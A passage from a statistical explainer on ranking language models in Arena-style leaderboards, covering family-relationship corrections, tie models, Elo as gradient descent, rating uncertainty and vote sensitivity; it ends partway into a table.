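New models often meet their predecessors soon after release, when Arena's voters and prompts may differ from those in earlier or later votes. This could make related models look easier to separate for reasons unrelated to similarity. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the main analysis under different assumptions:

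| Method | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Separate strengths for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks of each model removed | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Ties counted as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Launch timing doesn't seem to explain the effect, because unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The version multiplier stayed between 1.34 and 1.43 whichever family of models was left out.

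How ties are counted makes the most difference. Arena has long counted them as half wins, and under that rule the version multiplier falls about halfway to 1. Related models tie more often, in 44% of votes for versions and 43% for sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. These extra ties pull the average score towards 50% and hide part of the larger advantage in votes that aren't ties.

### A correction that barely moves the ranking

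Bakshi and colleagues' correction adds six numbers to the Bradley–Terry model with ties. Each kind of relationship gets one multiplier for the rating gap and another for the chance of a tie. On randomly held-out votes from the main dataset, the correction reduced log loss by about 0.001 per vote. The tie multipliers alone achieved about 95% of that gain. The rating-gap multipliers alone lowered the slope for related models from 1.09 to 1.04, removing roughly half of the error.

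To test whether the correction also works on models released later, Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers from the 2023–24 votes and applied them unchanged to the 2025 votes. The improvement in predicting the winner was too small to distinguish from zero. In similar tests within the older data, the correction was too large and made predictions for related models overconfident. A version based on the similarity of the answers did better, lowering the slope in the 2025 data from 1.11 to 1.00 and the typical error in win rates from 3.1 to 2.8 percentage points, but its gain in predicting the winner was also uncertain.

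Correcting for family relationships hardly changes the ranking. In the main dataset, the correction changed ratings by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8, and no two related models swapped places. This is because most of a model's votes come from matches against unrelated opponents, and a multiplier changes the size of a predicted lead but not which model is ahead.

This error matters most to a lab deciding whether its new model is better than the previous one. Bakshi and colleagues simulated that decision, assuming their estimated multipliers were correct. With 300 direct votes between the two versions, the estimated win rate was typically off by 2.8 percentage points. With 3,000 votes against unrelated opponents, the win rate estimated from ordinary ratings was still off by 2.7 points, because most of that error doesn't shrink with more votes. Comparing the two versions directly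 is therefore a better way to estimate how often the new one beats the old one.

### What a tie counts for

Suppose A wins 50 of 100 votes against B, loses 20 and ties 30. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 65% and leads by 108 rating points. If we drop the ties, A wins 71% of the remaining votes and leads by 159 points. Both gaps are correct, but the 108-point gap predicts A's average score, while the 159-point gap predicts how often A wins when there is a winner. If we tested the 108-point gap only on votes with a winner, the ratings would seem to underestimate A's win rate, even if they predicted average scores perfectly.

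A third option is to predict wins, losses and ties separately. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* describes two established ways to extend the Bradley–Terry model. Davidson's model, from 1970, uses a number ν that sets how common ties are:

- P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + ν√(p_A × p_B))
- P(tie) = ν√(p_A × p_B) / (p_A + p_B + ν√(p_A × p_B))

The odds of A winning rather than losing are p_A to p_B, as in the ordinary model. Ties are most common between equal players. In a batch fit, a tie still counts as half a win towards each player's total score, but the model also predicts the number of ties.

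Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, treats a tie as a difference too small for the judge to notice. A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + θ × p_B), where θ is at least 1. The same formula with A and B swapped gives B's chance of winning, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If we set both models so that equal players tie a third of the time, they give these predictions when A's strength is 3 and B's is 1:

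| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 52.3% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Rao and Kupper | 60.0% | 25.7% | 14.3% |

A single number for ties often isn't enough. In chess, draws become more common as players get stronger. Milvang's model predicts that two equal players will draw 29% of the time if both have 1800 points and 49% if both have 2400. Each player's expected score is 50% in both cases, but the predicted chance of winning is 35.5% at 1800 points and 25.5% at 2400.

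Arena's language models also differ in how often they tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* fitted both statistical models to about 1.4 million comparisons. With one tie number for all pairs, the errors in fitting ties exceeded 10%. The paper then gave each language model its own set of tie numbers, which combine to set the tie rate for each pair. This reduced those errors by a factor of about 100.

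That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the version behind the paper's main ranking has 20 tie numbers for each of 129 AI models, or 2,580 in total, and only 3,455 pairs to fit. A version this flexible should reproduce the recorded tie rates closely. Bakshi and colleagues describe the framework's results on held-out data as mixed. The top of the ranking stayed stable under the more elaborate statistical models, but lower positions varied more.

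### Does a tie mean that two models are equal?

Elo's update treats a tie as evidence that two players are closer in strength than their ratings suggest, so the favourite loses points. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether this makes sense for language models. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will probably both answer correctly, and the tie mostly reflects how easy the question was.

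The researchers tested this on three sets of Arena votes, covering ordinary text conversations, searches and questions about images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the votes were ties. They predicted every vote from the models' ratings just before it, predicting a tie if the two expected scores were close enough. Then they repeated the test without updating the ratings after ties, but still tried to predict the ties.

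On average, ignoring ties improved the share of correct predictions for all four rating systems. The relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For Elo on the search data, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help, so the gain came from leaving out ties.

In these results, updating after ties made online ratings slightly worse at picking the most likely outcome, but that doesn't mean ignoring ties improves calibration. This measure counts a forecast as correct whether it gave the winner 51% or 90%, whereas log loss would score the 90% forecast better.

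Tang and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely for prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. This supports the idea that a tie often depends on the question, at least when the question is very easy or has a clear answer. Most of the other ratings made no significant difference.

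Their other argument is weaker. They found that the chance of a tie hardly depended on how close two models' ratings were. It fell slightly only among the widest tenth of rating gaps, to between 0.89 and 0.96 times the usual level. But Davidson's model also predicts a small effect. If equally rated models tie 33.3% of the time, models 100 points apart should tie 32.4% of the time, and models 200 points apart 29.9%, which is 0.90 times the rate for equally rated models. A nearly flat tie rate is therefore compatible with Davidson's model, in which ties are most common between equally rated models.

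Ignoring ties can also hide the most important result, which may be that two systems usually tie. Suppose A wins three of 100 votes against B, loses one and ties the other 96. Dropping the ties puts A 191 points ahead based on only four votes, while counting them as half wins puts A 7 points ahead. A rating model with a separate tie rate for this pair could keep the three-to-one odds and also predict that 96% of votes will be ties, but four votes are still too few to trust those odds.

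## Why does Elo often predict better than richer models when matches are few?

Elo often predicts better than richer models when matches are few because it estimates only one number per player. Models that can represent cycles, or that keep a separate win rate for every pair of players, can fit patterns that Elo can't. But they need far more matches before their predictions reflect the players more than luck. This is the central finding of *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* by Tang, Wang and Jin, which rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight of its main datasets but found that Elo still predicted most of the same games better than more flexible models did.

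### An Elo update is one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly changing each of a model's parameters a little, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Elo's rule takes one such step on the log loss after each match, which is called online gradient descent.

The derivation is easiest in log-odds, where one unit equals 400/ln(10), or about 174, rating points. Let θ_A and θ_B be the two ratings in these units, let p = 1/(1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A)) be A's expected score, and let s be 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses. The log loss of the match is −s × ln(p) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − p). As θ_A rises, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of the loss is:

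slope = −(s/p − (1 − s)/(1 − p)) × p(1 − p)

= −(s × (1 − p) − (1 − s) × p) = −(s − p)

The slope for B has the opposite sign, so a downhill step of size η adds η × (s − p) to A's rating and subtracts the same amount from B's. This is Elo's update with K = 174 × η, so K = 32 corresponds to a step size of 0.184.

The log loss is also convex in the ratings, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

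### Splitting the loss in two

Regret is the total loss of the online forecasts minus the total loss of the best fixed ratings that someone could have chosen after seeing every result. Rearranging the definition gives:

total loss = loss of the best fixed ratings + regret

In the earlier example, A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, A wins the first two matches and B wins the third. Elo gave these results probabilities of 50.0%, 54.6% and 41.3%, for a total loss of 2.183. The best fixed ratings give A a two-in-three chance in each match, for a total loss of 1.910. The regret is the difference, 0.273, or 0.091 per match.

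Tang, Wang and Jin call the first part of the sum the model misspecification error. The name is slightly misleading, because this part also includes the luck in the matches, which remains even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

A richer model can fit the full record more closely than Elo, but it usually has more regret because it must learn more parameters from the same matches. Elo predicts better when this extra regret is larger than the improvement in fit.

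### What the bound guarantees

For N players and T matches, Elo's average regret is at most:

C × √(N/T)

Here C is a constant. The bound comes from a general theorem about online gradient descent in a textbook by the computer scientist Elad Hazan. The theorem requires a convex loss, ratings that stay within a fixed range, and steps that shrink in proportion to √(N/t), where t is the number of matches so far. Quadrupling the number of matches halves the bound.

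The theorem holds however the results arise, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, players improve, or matchmaking depends on earlier results. Regret can even be negative if players change, because online ratings, unlike fixed ratings, can follow a player's improvement.

However, the bound limits only how far Elo falls behind the best fixed ratings, which may also predict badly. In the cycle where each player beats the next 80% of the time, Elo could have zero regret and still be useless for predicting who wins.

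The bound is also too loose to explain Elo's success with few matches, because it describes how quickly regret must shrink in the worst case. Tang, Wang and Jin observed ratings within 5 log-odds units of zero, or about 870 points, which makes C about 21. For their StarCraft data, the bound on average regret is then 4.8, but Elo's entire log loss was 0.571, so its actual regret was far smaller. The bound falls below 0.693, the loss from always predicting 50%, only when there are more than about 940 matches for each player in the pool.

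Chess federations don't get this guarantee if they keep K constant. In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) give a simple example in which the average regret of gradient descent with a constant step never falls to zero. For two equal players at K = 32, the permanent noise in their rating gap adds about 0.025 to the log loss of every match. This is larger than most of the differences between rating systems reported below. In those comparisons, Tang, Wang and Jin used an Elo system whose K shrinks.

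### The cost of extra numbers

The richer models in the comparison are Elo2k, which gives each player eight numbers in this version, and a table of separate win rates for every pair. For a pool of 1,000 players and 20,000 matches, about as sparse as the StarCraft data, they compare with Elo as follows:

| Model | Numbers to learn | Matches per number |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 1,000 | 20 |
| Elo2k | 8,000 | 2.5 |
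| Separate win rates | 499,500 | 0.04 |

An Elo rating draws on a player's matches against all opponents, while the pairwise method uses only earlier matches between the same two players. The pairwise method predicts a player's chance of winning as (5 + wins)/(10 + matches). This gives each player 50% if the two have never met, and 54.5% to a player who won their single previous match. When matches are few, most of its forecasts are therefore close to 50%.

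A common statistical approximation helps to estimate when a richer model is worth using. A model with d parameters fitted to T matches has a log loss on new matches about d/(2T) above the best it could achieve. The approximation assumes a batch fit with many matches per parameter, so it understates the excess loss when a model learns online from sparse data. In a pool of 1,000 players, Elo2k has about 7,000 more parameters than Elo, so its excess loss is about 3,500/T higher. The table shows how many matches are needed before different improvements in fit outweigh this difference.

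| Improvement in log loss from a better fit | Matches needed in total | Matches played by each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 270,000 | 540 |
| 0.0035 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 0.0005 | 7 million | 14,000 |

The number of matches that richer models need to predict better than Elo therefore depends on how much of the results a single rating per player fails to capture.

### Predictions on real games

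Tang, Wang and Jin averaged the log loss of each system's forecasts over the whole record, and also included Glicko and TrueSkill. These are the results for five datasets, ordered by the average number of matches per player:

| Dataset | Matches per player | Elo | Better of Glicko and TrueSkill | Elo2k | Separate win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
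| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | not reported |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,600 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Arena | 23,200 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Estimating a separate win rate for each pair did worst on StarCraft, where there were only 427,042 matches for 243 million possible pairs. On Scrabble, it was hardly better than always predicting 50%. Both richer models beat Elo on Hearthstone, which has only 27 deck types. The improvement was small in absolute terms because Hearthstone is hard to predict. Compared with always predicting 50%, Elo lowered the log loss by 0.0033 and Elo2k by 0.0084.

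Go is an exception, because Elo2k beat Elo there even though players averaged only 60 matches each. Elo2k was also slightly ahead on chess. But Glicko and TrueSkill beat Elo on Go too, and one of them beat Elo2k, so Elo2k's win doesn't show that Go needs a richer model of strength. Elo's K shrank for everyone as the total number of matches grew, so the ratings of players who joined late moved slowly. Glicko and TrueSkill avoid this by making larger updates for newcomers, which may explain their better results.

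### The same games with more matches

Games differ in more than the number of matches, so Tang, Wang and Jin also compared sparse and dense versions of the same game. They generated random results from fixed tables of win rates for AlphaStar's StarCraft agents and for two variants of Blotto. The dense versions had ten times as many matches as the sparse ones. Each AlphaStar agent played about 1,800 matches in the sparse version and 17,700 in the dense one.

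Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill generally predicted best on sparse data, and the richer models generally predicted best on dense data. The researchers put the boundary at roughly 1,000 matches for each player in the pool, which means each player plays about 2,000, since every match involves two players. The Go and chess results show that this boundary is only approximate.

Part of the evidence depends on how the dense versions were made. The main text describes the added matches as identical copies, while the appendix describes ten independent random results per pairing. Independent results would make the test fair, but identical copies would give an unfair advantage to flexible models, which could memorise a lucky result and then predict its repetition.

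They also filtered the real Go data to players with at least 5,000 games, which left 480 players and about 2,150 matches each. Elo2k beat Elo on these matches too, and on a filtered set of online games from eight chess variants, including Crazyhouse and Atomic. A single rating describes a player unusually poorly across eight variants, so a richer model has more to gain here than in ordinary chess.

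Simulations gave similar results. Tang, Wang and Jin generated 100,000 matches among 1,000 players, and as many among 100, with win rates that were transitive but didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. In one version, the better player always had a 60% chance of winning. With a large pool, the best fixed ratings for that version have a log loss of about 0.680, compared with 0.673 for the true win rates, and more matches can't remove this difference. Elo still compared well with richer models when there were 1,000 players with about 200 matches each, because the richer models were far from learning the pattern. With 100 players and 2,000 matches each, richer models could overtake it.

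In another simulation, the win rates of 1,000 players drifted over time, and players met only opponents within 100 places of them in the current Elo ranking. Elo still predicted reasonably well, while Elo2k got much worse. A model that learns more slowly is at a disadvantage if the players change before it has learned.

Bertrand and colleagues got better results from richer models partly because their data were dense. The models could learn from most of the win rates in each table and didn't have to estimate them from a handful of matches. Even so, adding more numbers to the model made predictions worse on two tables that contained only noise and on the tables for the board games Connect Four and Quoridor. They couldn't explain the board game results.

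### Why Arena gains nothing

Elo2k and separate win rates both did slightly worse than Elo on Arena, even though Arena has far more matches per player than Hearthstone. Arena averages 181 matches per possible pair of players and Hearthstone 178, so the number of matches doesn't explain the result.

Elo2k predicts worse than Elo on Arena but better on Hearthstone because it finds more in Hearthstone's matches that Elo misses. Even when fitted to Arena's votes after the fact, Elo2k matches them hardly better than Elo does, so its extra parameters mostly pick up noise. By the approximation above, these parameters should add about 0.0003 to the log loss on Arena, and Elo2k's loss was 0.0004 higher than Elo's. On Hearthstone they should add 0.0015, but Elo2k's loss was 0.0051 lower, so the better fit must have reduced the loss by several times what the extra parameters added.

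More votes would further reduce Elo2k's estimation error on Arena, but they wouldn't create patterns for it to fit, so its predictions would at best be marginally better than Elo's.

### Was the comparison fair to the richer models?

Tang, Wang and Jin tuned each system's settings, such as how quickly its steps shrink, on the same matches they used to compare the systems, so none of the systems was forecasting completely unseen data. This probably made every score only slightly too good, because there were few settings and many matches.

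The way they chose each model's settings may have mattered more. They minimised the running average loss at 30 points along the record, with an extra penalty whenever it rose above 0.693. This favours settings that work well early. A richer model might have predicted better by the end with settings that made it worse at first. They also tested Elo2k only with eight numbers per player, although a version with two would have had much less to learn.

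Some of Elo2k's poor performance on sparse data could also come from the initial values of its parameters rather than the number of them. They started at random values between 0 and 0.1, and each update is proportional to the opponent's parameters, so early updates are small. At the same step size, the first match between two players moves Elo2k's prediction only about a fortieth as far as Elo's. A larger step size can make up for this at the start, but may be too large once the parameters have grown.

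*A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) makes this objection more broadly, arguing that mElo usually does worse than Elo largely because people have used faulty updates and starting values. An Elo update cannot exceed K, but an mElo update grows with the opponent's parameters, so mElo ratings can shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

In the guide's example, two players have small vectors of equal length at right angles, the step size is 0.9, and the favourite's true win rate is 60%. Each win by the favourite lengthens both vectors by about 45%, and each loss shortens them by about 45%. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the vectors are a fifth of their original length, and the prediction has moved towards 50% instead of the true 60%.

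This example uses a very large step, equivalent to K = 156 in Elo. With a step of 0.1, the vectors would shrink in this way only if the favourite's true win rate were below about 51%. The guide also warns against giving everyone the same starting vector, because this prevents the model from learning some patterns. Tang, Wang and Jin used random starting values and tuned step sizes that decreased over time, so these two faults are unlikely to explain most of their results. The guide proposes scaling each update by the length of the players' vectors, but tests the complete method only on 4,000 matches among three players who beat one another in a cycle.

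Richer models would still need more data even with better updates, as the guide acknowledges. In a batch fit with everyone else's ratings fixed, a newcomer needs one win and one loss to get a finite Elo rating. Under the guide's conditions, a newcomer described by eight numbers needs at least nine results against suitably varied opponents.

Thorrez's *EsportsBench* provides a separate test, using competitive video games. It collects 20 datasets of professional and amateur matches and keeps the final year of each for testing, so that settings aren't chosen using the test matches. All 20 are sparse, with averages of about 7 to 38 matches per competitor. A few established players have many matches, and many competitors appear only once or a few times. The guide cites this benchmark as part of its evidence that mElo usually predicts worse than Elo.

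The Elo system in the comparison may also have been at a disadvantage because it didn't adjust its predictions for noise in the ratings. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, argues that this noise requires a different scale for predicting matches than for updating ratings. Adjusting the scale substantially improved predictions. Szczecinski also found that most national teams' ratings hadn't converged in six years of men's international football rankings, so this noise matters most when matches are few. Glicko already makes a similar adjustment by shrinking uncertain rating gaps.

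### Errors that a good average hides

A low average loss can also hide bad predictions for rare pairings. Suppose Elo gives a player an 80% chance of beating an opponent, but the player actually wins only 20% of the time. This error raises the log loss of their matches by 0.83. If these matches make up one in 1,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0008, which is less than most of the differences between Elo and Elo2k in the table of real games.

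This can be true even when Elo's predictions for each player are correct on average. Elo's update rule makes a player's total score minus their total predicted score equal to the change in their rating divided by K. If a player's rating rises by 300 points over 1,000 matches at K = 32, their total score was 300/32, or about 9.4, higher than predicted. That is an average error of less than one percentage point per match.

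Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that this average error disappears in the long run for every player who appears often enough, if ratings don't grow too fast. They confirmed the effect on Arena votes. The largest step they tried, equivalent to a K of about 9, removed the error fastest but had the highest log loss. A step equivalent to a K of about 2 balanced the two better.

But in the cycle where each player beats the next 80% of the time, Elo correctly predicts that each player's average win rate is 50%, even though its prediction for every pairing is off by 30 percentage points. The errors cancel only because each player meets both opponents equally often.

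Matchmaking makes some errors harder to notice. Tang, Wang and Jin found that stronger players tended to meet stronger opponents in seven of their eight main datasets, including Arena. In the chess data, most games were between players within 20 percentile points of each other in rating. The average loss therefore mostly measures predictions for fairly similar players, and is weaker evidence of how well Elo would predict a match between players with very different ratings.

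## How many matches does a rating need?

The margin of error of a rating shrinks with the square root of the number of matches, so halving it takes four times as many matches. About 100 matches against evenly matched opponents determine a rating to within 68 points, and 10,000 determine it to within 7. Separating two nearly equal models can take more than 100,000 matches between them. A rating also depends on how the matches connect the players, not only on how many matches there are.

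### The standard error of a rating

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value by chance. Suppose a player has n matches, without ties, against equally strong opponents whose ratings we already know well. The standard error of the player's rating follows in three steps:

1. Each match is like a coin toss, so the player's share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n.
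2. Near 50%, each extra rating point raises the expected score by about 0.00144.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 347/√n points.

After 100 matches, the standard error is about 35 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives ±68 points.

The formula comes close to the margins that Arena publishes. IT之家 reprinted these for the text list of 16–22 November 2026:

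| Model | Votes | Formula | Arena's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,262 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27,193 | ±4.1 | ±5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,188 | ±2.3 | ±3 |

Arena's margins are slightly wider for the models with many votes. The opponents' ratings contain errors too, and a leading model often meets weaker opponents, which makes its results less informative. Ties narrow the margins, because a half point varies less than a win or a loss.

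For uneven matches, the standard error is 174/√S, where S adds up p(1 − p) over the player's matches and p is the player's expected score in each. An even match contributes 0.25 to S, while a match with a 400-point gap contributes only 0.083. The table shows how many matches give the same precision as 100 even ones:

| Rating gap to the opponents | Matches needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 137 |
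| 400 | 303 |
| 800 | 2,550 |

At 800 points, the favourite wins 99% of the time, so most results tell us almost nothing new.

### Two points apart

In the week to 6 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text list with 1507 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505, according to IT之家. A 2-point lead predicts that Fable wins 50.3% of their matches.

If the two models play each other n times, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of 347/√n points. The 95% margin shrinks to 2 points after about 116,000 matches. If the true gap is exactly 2 points, the interval would still include zero about half the time, even with that many matches. Having an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 237,000 matches.

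Comparing the models through other opponents takes more matches, because the errors in both ratings contribute to the error in the gap. Each model would need about 232,000 matches against opponents with well-established ratings to reach the same 2-point margin, or 464,000 in total, four times as many as in direct play. Arena had 27,189 votes for Fable and 72,099 for Opus. Their published margins of 5 and 4 points imply a margin of about 6 points for the gap, three times the lead.

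### When a rating has no finite value

These calculations assume that the batch fit gives every player a finite rating. It doesn't if one player has won every match, or if a group of players has won every match against players outside the group. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and the only match between the two pairs was a win for A over C. Raising A's and B's ratings equally makes that win more likely without changing the predictions for the other matches played, so the gap between the pairs grows to infinity.

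The mathematician Lester Ford published the exact condition for finite ratings in 1957. However we divide the players into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. A tie is also enough if the fit counts it as half a win for each side. A record can violate the condition in two ways:

- One group has won every match against the other, so the gap between them is infinite.
- The groups have never met, so any gap between them fits the results equally well and they have no common scale.

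Ratings can be infinite even when a chain of matches connects everyone. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, asked language models to compare their own solutions to a problem. Each trial linked five solutions with only four comparisons, so each comparison is the only result between the solutions on either side of it. One side therefore has no win over the other, which makes the ratings infinite in every trial.

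Without ties, N players need at least N matches. With exactly N, Ford's condition holds only if the results form a ring in which each player beats the next, and then every player gets the same rating.

### What a penalty adds

Chaudhury and colleagues solved the problem with a penalty on large strengths. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood alone, they maximised:

log-likelihood − (1/(2C)) × (sum of the squared strengths)

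Strengths here are in log-odds, with zero as the average. The penalty is equivalent to a prior, which here means assuming before any matches that strengths follow a bell curve with variance C. Chaudhury and colleagues used C = 1, which is a standard deviation of 174 rating points. They tried several values, and results got worse below 1 but stayed stable above it.

The penalty makes every rating finite but pulls it towards the average. Here is its effect with C = 1 on a player whose opponents all have known, average ratings:

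| Record | Lead without the penalty | Lead with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wins in 10 | infinite | 284 |
| 9 wins in 10 | 382 | 216 |
| 90 wins in 100 | 382 | 346 |
| 900 wins in 1,000 | 382 | 378 |

After a player wins nine of ten matches, the penalty lowers their expected score in the next match from 90% to 78%. This bias disappears as they play more matches. The penalty also makes the rating fluctuate less, a worthwhile trade if most newcomers are close to average, but not for an exceptionally strong newcomer.

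An unbeaten player's rating depends more on the choice of prior than on the record. Another common remedy, adding one imaginary tie against an average opponent, puts the player with ten wins in ten matches at 529 points, compared with 284 under the penalty. The ten wins alone give only a rough lower limit on the rating, since a player rated 183 points above its opponents would win all ten matches 5% of the time.

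A penalty can also hide the fact that two groups have never played each other. Moving a whole group up or down doesn't change the likelihood, so the penalty alone determines where the group goes, and it sets each group's average rating to zero. If one group consists of grandmasters and the other of beginners, the average grandmaster and the average beginner get the same rating. The list appears to put both groups on a common scale, although no match supports comparing them.

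### Thin links between groups

A few matches between two groups of models put them on a common scale, but only imprecisely. Suppose each model has played 10,000 even matches inside its own group, enough for a margin of 7 points, but only 25 even matches connect the groups. Comparing models from different groups then has a margin of about 136 points. Another 75 matches between the groups would halve that margin, while doubling the matches inside the groups would hardly change it.

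If the matches that link two groups of models happened to favour one group, every model in that group is rated too high, by the same amount, relative to every model in the other.

The margin beside a single rating may not show the problem. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) estimates a model's uncertainty from its own matches alone. This shortcut is quick and reasonable for a densely connected pool, but in the example it would still give every model a margin of 7 points.

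Oyarhoseini and colleagues also measured how removing a model and all its matches changes a leaderboard. From a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, they deleted the model with the most influence on the order, which removed 6.2% of the votes. This moved 28 of the remaining models, one by 10 places. Across their datasets, connectivity was the strongest predictor of how much removing a model changed the order.

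### Choosing the next match

Another 1,000 votes from even matches would reduce Gemini 4 Carbon's margin of error from 10.4 to 9.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 2.35 to 2.33. Active sampling therefore chooses the next match by how much information it should add. It favours models with few matches and opponents of similar strength, but pairing some models more often than others can bias the ratings if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold.

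Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested a version of active sampling that calculates which additional matches would most narrow one chosen model's interval. Twelve such matches narrowed it by 0.17% to 0.72%, depending on the dataset. A simpler method modelled on Arena's own active sampling narrowed it slightly less on average. Twelve random matches narrowed it by at most 0.08%, but random selection is a weak baseline because most random matches don't involve the chosen model. The researchers assumed that the favourite would win every added match, so the test measures how well the method chooses pairs but not how real, unpredictable results would affect the interval.

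Swiss pairing comes from chess tournaments in which players meet others with similar scores. Xu and colleagues adapted it for language models as Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM. SWIM compares a new model with one opponent on a whole set of instructions, updates the model's rating with a Bradley–Terry fit, and uses the new rating to help choose the next opponent. Each step roughly halves the part of the list left to search, so a list of M models requires about log2(M) opponents instead of M − 1. That means 5 instead of 19 for a list of 20, or 9 instead of 426 for a list of 427, the length of Arena's.

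SWIM's rankings of up to 20 models agreed with Arena's almost as well as rankings from a full round robin, in which every model meets every other. This shows that a few well-chosen opponents are enough to rank a model roughly correctly. But agreement between rankings is a coarse measure. With 5 opponents instead of 19 and the same number of instructions for each, a new model plays about a quarter as many matches. Some of the missing matches would have been too one-sided to be informative, but having fewer matches still leaves more uncertainty about how the model compares with others that have similar ratings.

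### Sharing results across tasks

Rating models separately on coding, mathematics and other tasks leaves fewer votes for each rating. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) reduces this problem by assuming that a few hidden abilities explain a model's strength on every task. A model's strength on a task is a weighted sum of its levels of these abilities, with weights that depend on the task.

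They tested this on 81,150 Arena votes, covering 30 models and 10 task categories. Ten separate Bradley–Terry fits have 290 numbers to estimate. With three hidden abilities, the shared fit has only 108. Li and colleagues then used random fractions of the votes and measured what share of each task's top five the two methods got wrong:

| Votes used | Shared fit | Separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 58% | 65% |
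| 8,115 | 36% | 43% |
| 16,230 | 29% | 33% |
| 40,575 | 22% | 20% |

Sharing helped when votes were scarce, but neither method was reliable with 1,623 votes, about 160 per task. With half the data, the separate fits were slightly better. This may be because three abilities can't describe a model that is unusually good or bad at one task, and more votes don't remove that error.

The test also gave each method an advantage. The "correct" top fives came from separate fits to all the votes, which helps the separate fits, especially when they use half of those votes. The other method benefited because Li and colleagues chose three abilities after examining the full dataset, which someone with only a few votes couldn't do.

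### From intervals to ranks

A leaderboard can rank models in a clear order without good evidence for it. According to IT之家, a higher-effort version of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder ranked third and fourth in the week to 29 November, though both had 1512 points. Arena publishes a rank spread, from a model's best possible rank to its worst, which shows how uncertain such positions are.

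The previous week's list shows how much this range can vary. Neon's High version was third with 1513 ± 9 points, from 5,555 votes. Its interval overlapped those of all nine others in the top ten, so it could have been anywhere from first to tenth or lower. Argon, with almost five times as many votes, could have been anywhere from first to fourth, judging by the rounded figures for the top ten.

The rank spread is conservative because it combines the best case for one model with the worst case for all the others. If two models each have a margin of 5 points, their intervals overlap until their ratings are 10 points apart. A direct test of the difference can distinguish them at about 7 points, because both ratings are unlikely to be wrong by the full margin in opposite directions.

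Arena's rule for ties is looser still, because two models' rank spreads can overlap even if their intervals don't. Carbon, the leader, could have been as low as third, behind Argon and Neon. Claude Fable 5.1, in ninth place with 1503 ± 5 points, could have been as high as third, because only Carbon and Argon were clearly ahead of it. Both spreads include third place, so Carbon and Fable tie under Arena's rule, even though the bottom of Carbon's interval was 9 points above the top of Fable's.

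With hundreds of models, separate intervals can also be too optimistic. About 5% of correct 95% intervals miss the true rating, so about 21 would miss on Arena's list of 427 models. Li and colleagues instead calculate intervals for the gaps between one model and each of its rivals, wide enough that all of them contain the true gaps at once 95% of the time. They then classify the model as in the top K, outside it or unresolved.

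### How few votes can change the leader?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so their method uses a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all votes and choose two closely rated models, one inside the top group and one outside.
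2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote, using a linear approximation instead of a new fit.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher-rated model ahead.
4. Fit the model again to the remaining votes and check whether the two have swapped places.

The final step is exact, so every reversal the method reports is real, but it may overlook a smaller set that would also work.

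Removing two votes (0.003%) from the set of 57,477 Arena votes changed the leader from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes were losses for the second-placed version, GPT-4-1106-preview, against models ranked 43rd and 45th, and unexpected losses like these affect a rating most.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to cover adding votes and reversing the results of votes. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the leader. The 2025 column is from Huang and colleagues, and the 2026 columns are from Oyarhoseini and colleagues.

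| Dataset | Matches | Removed (2025) | Removed (2026) | Reversed (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
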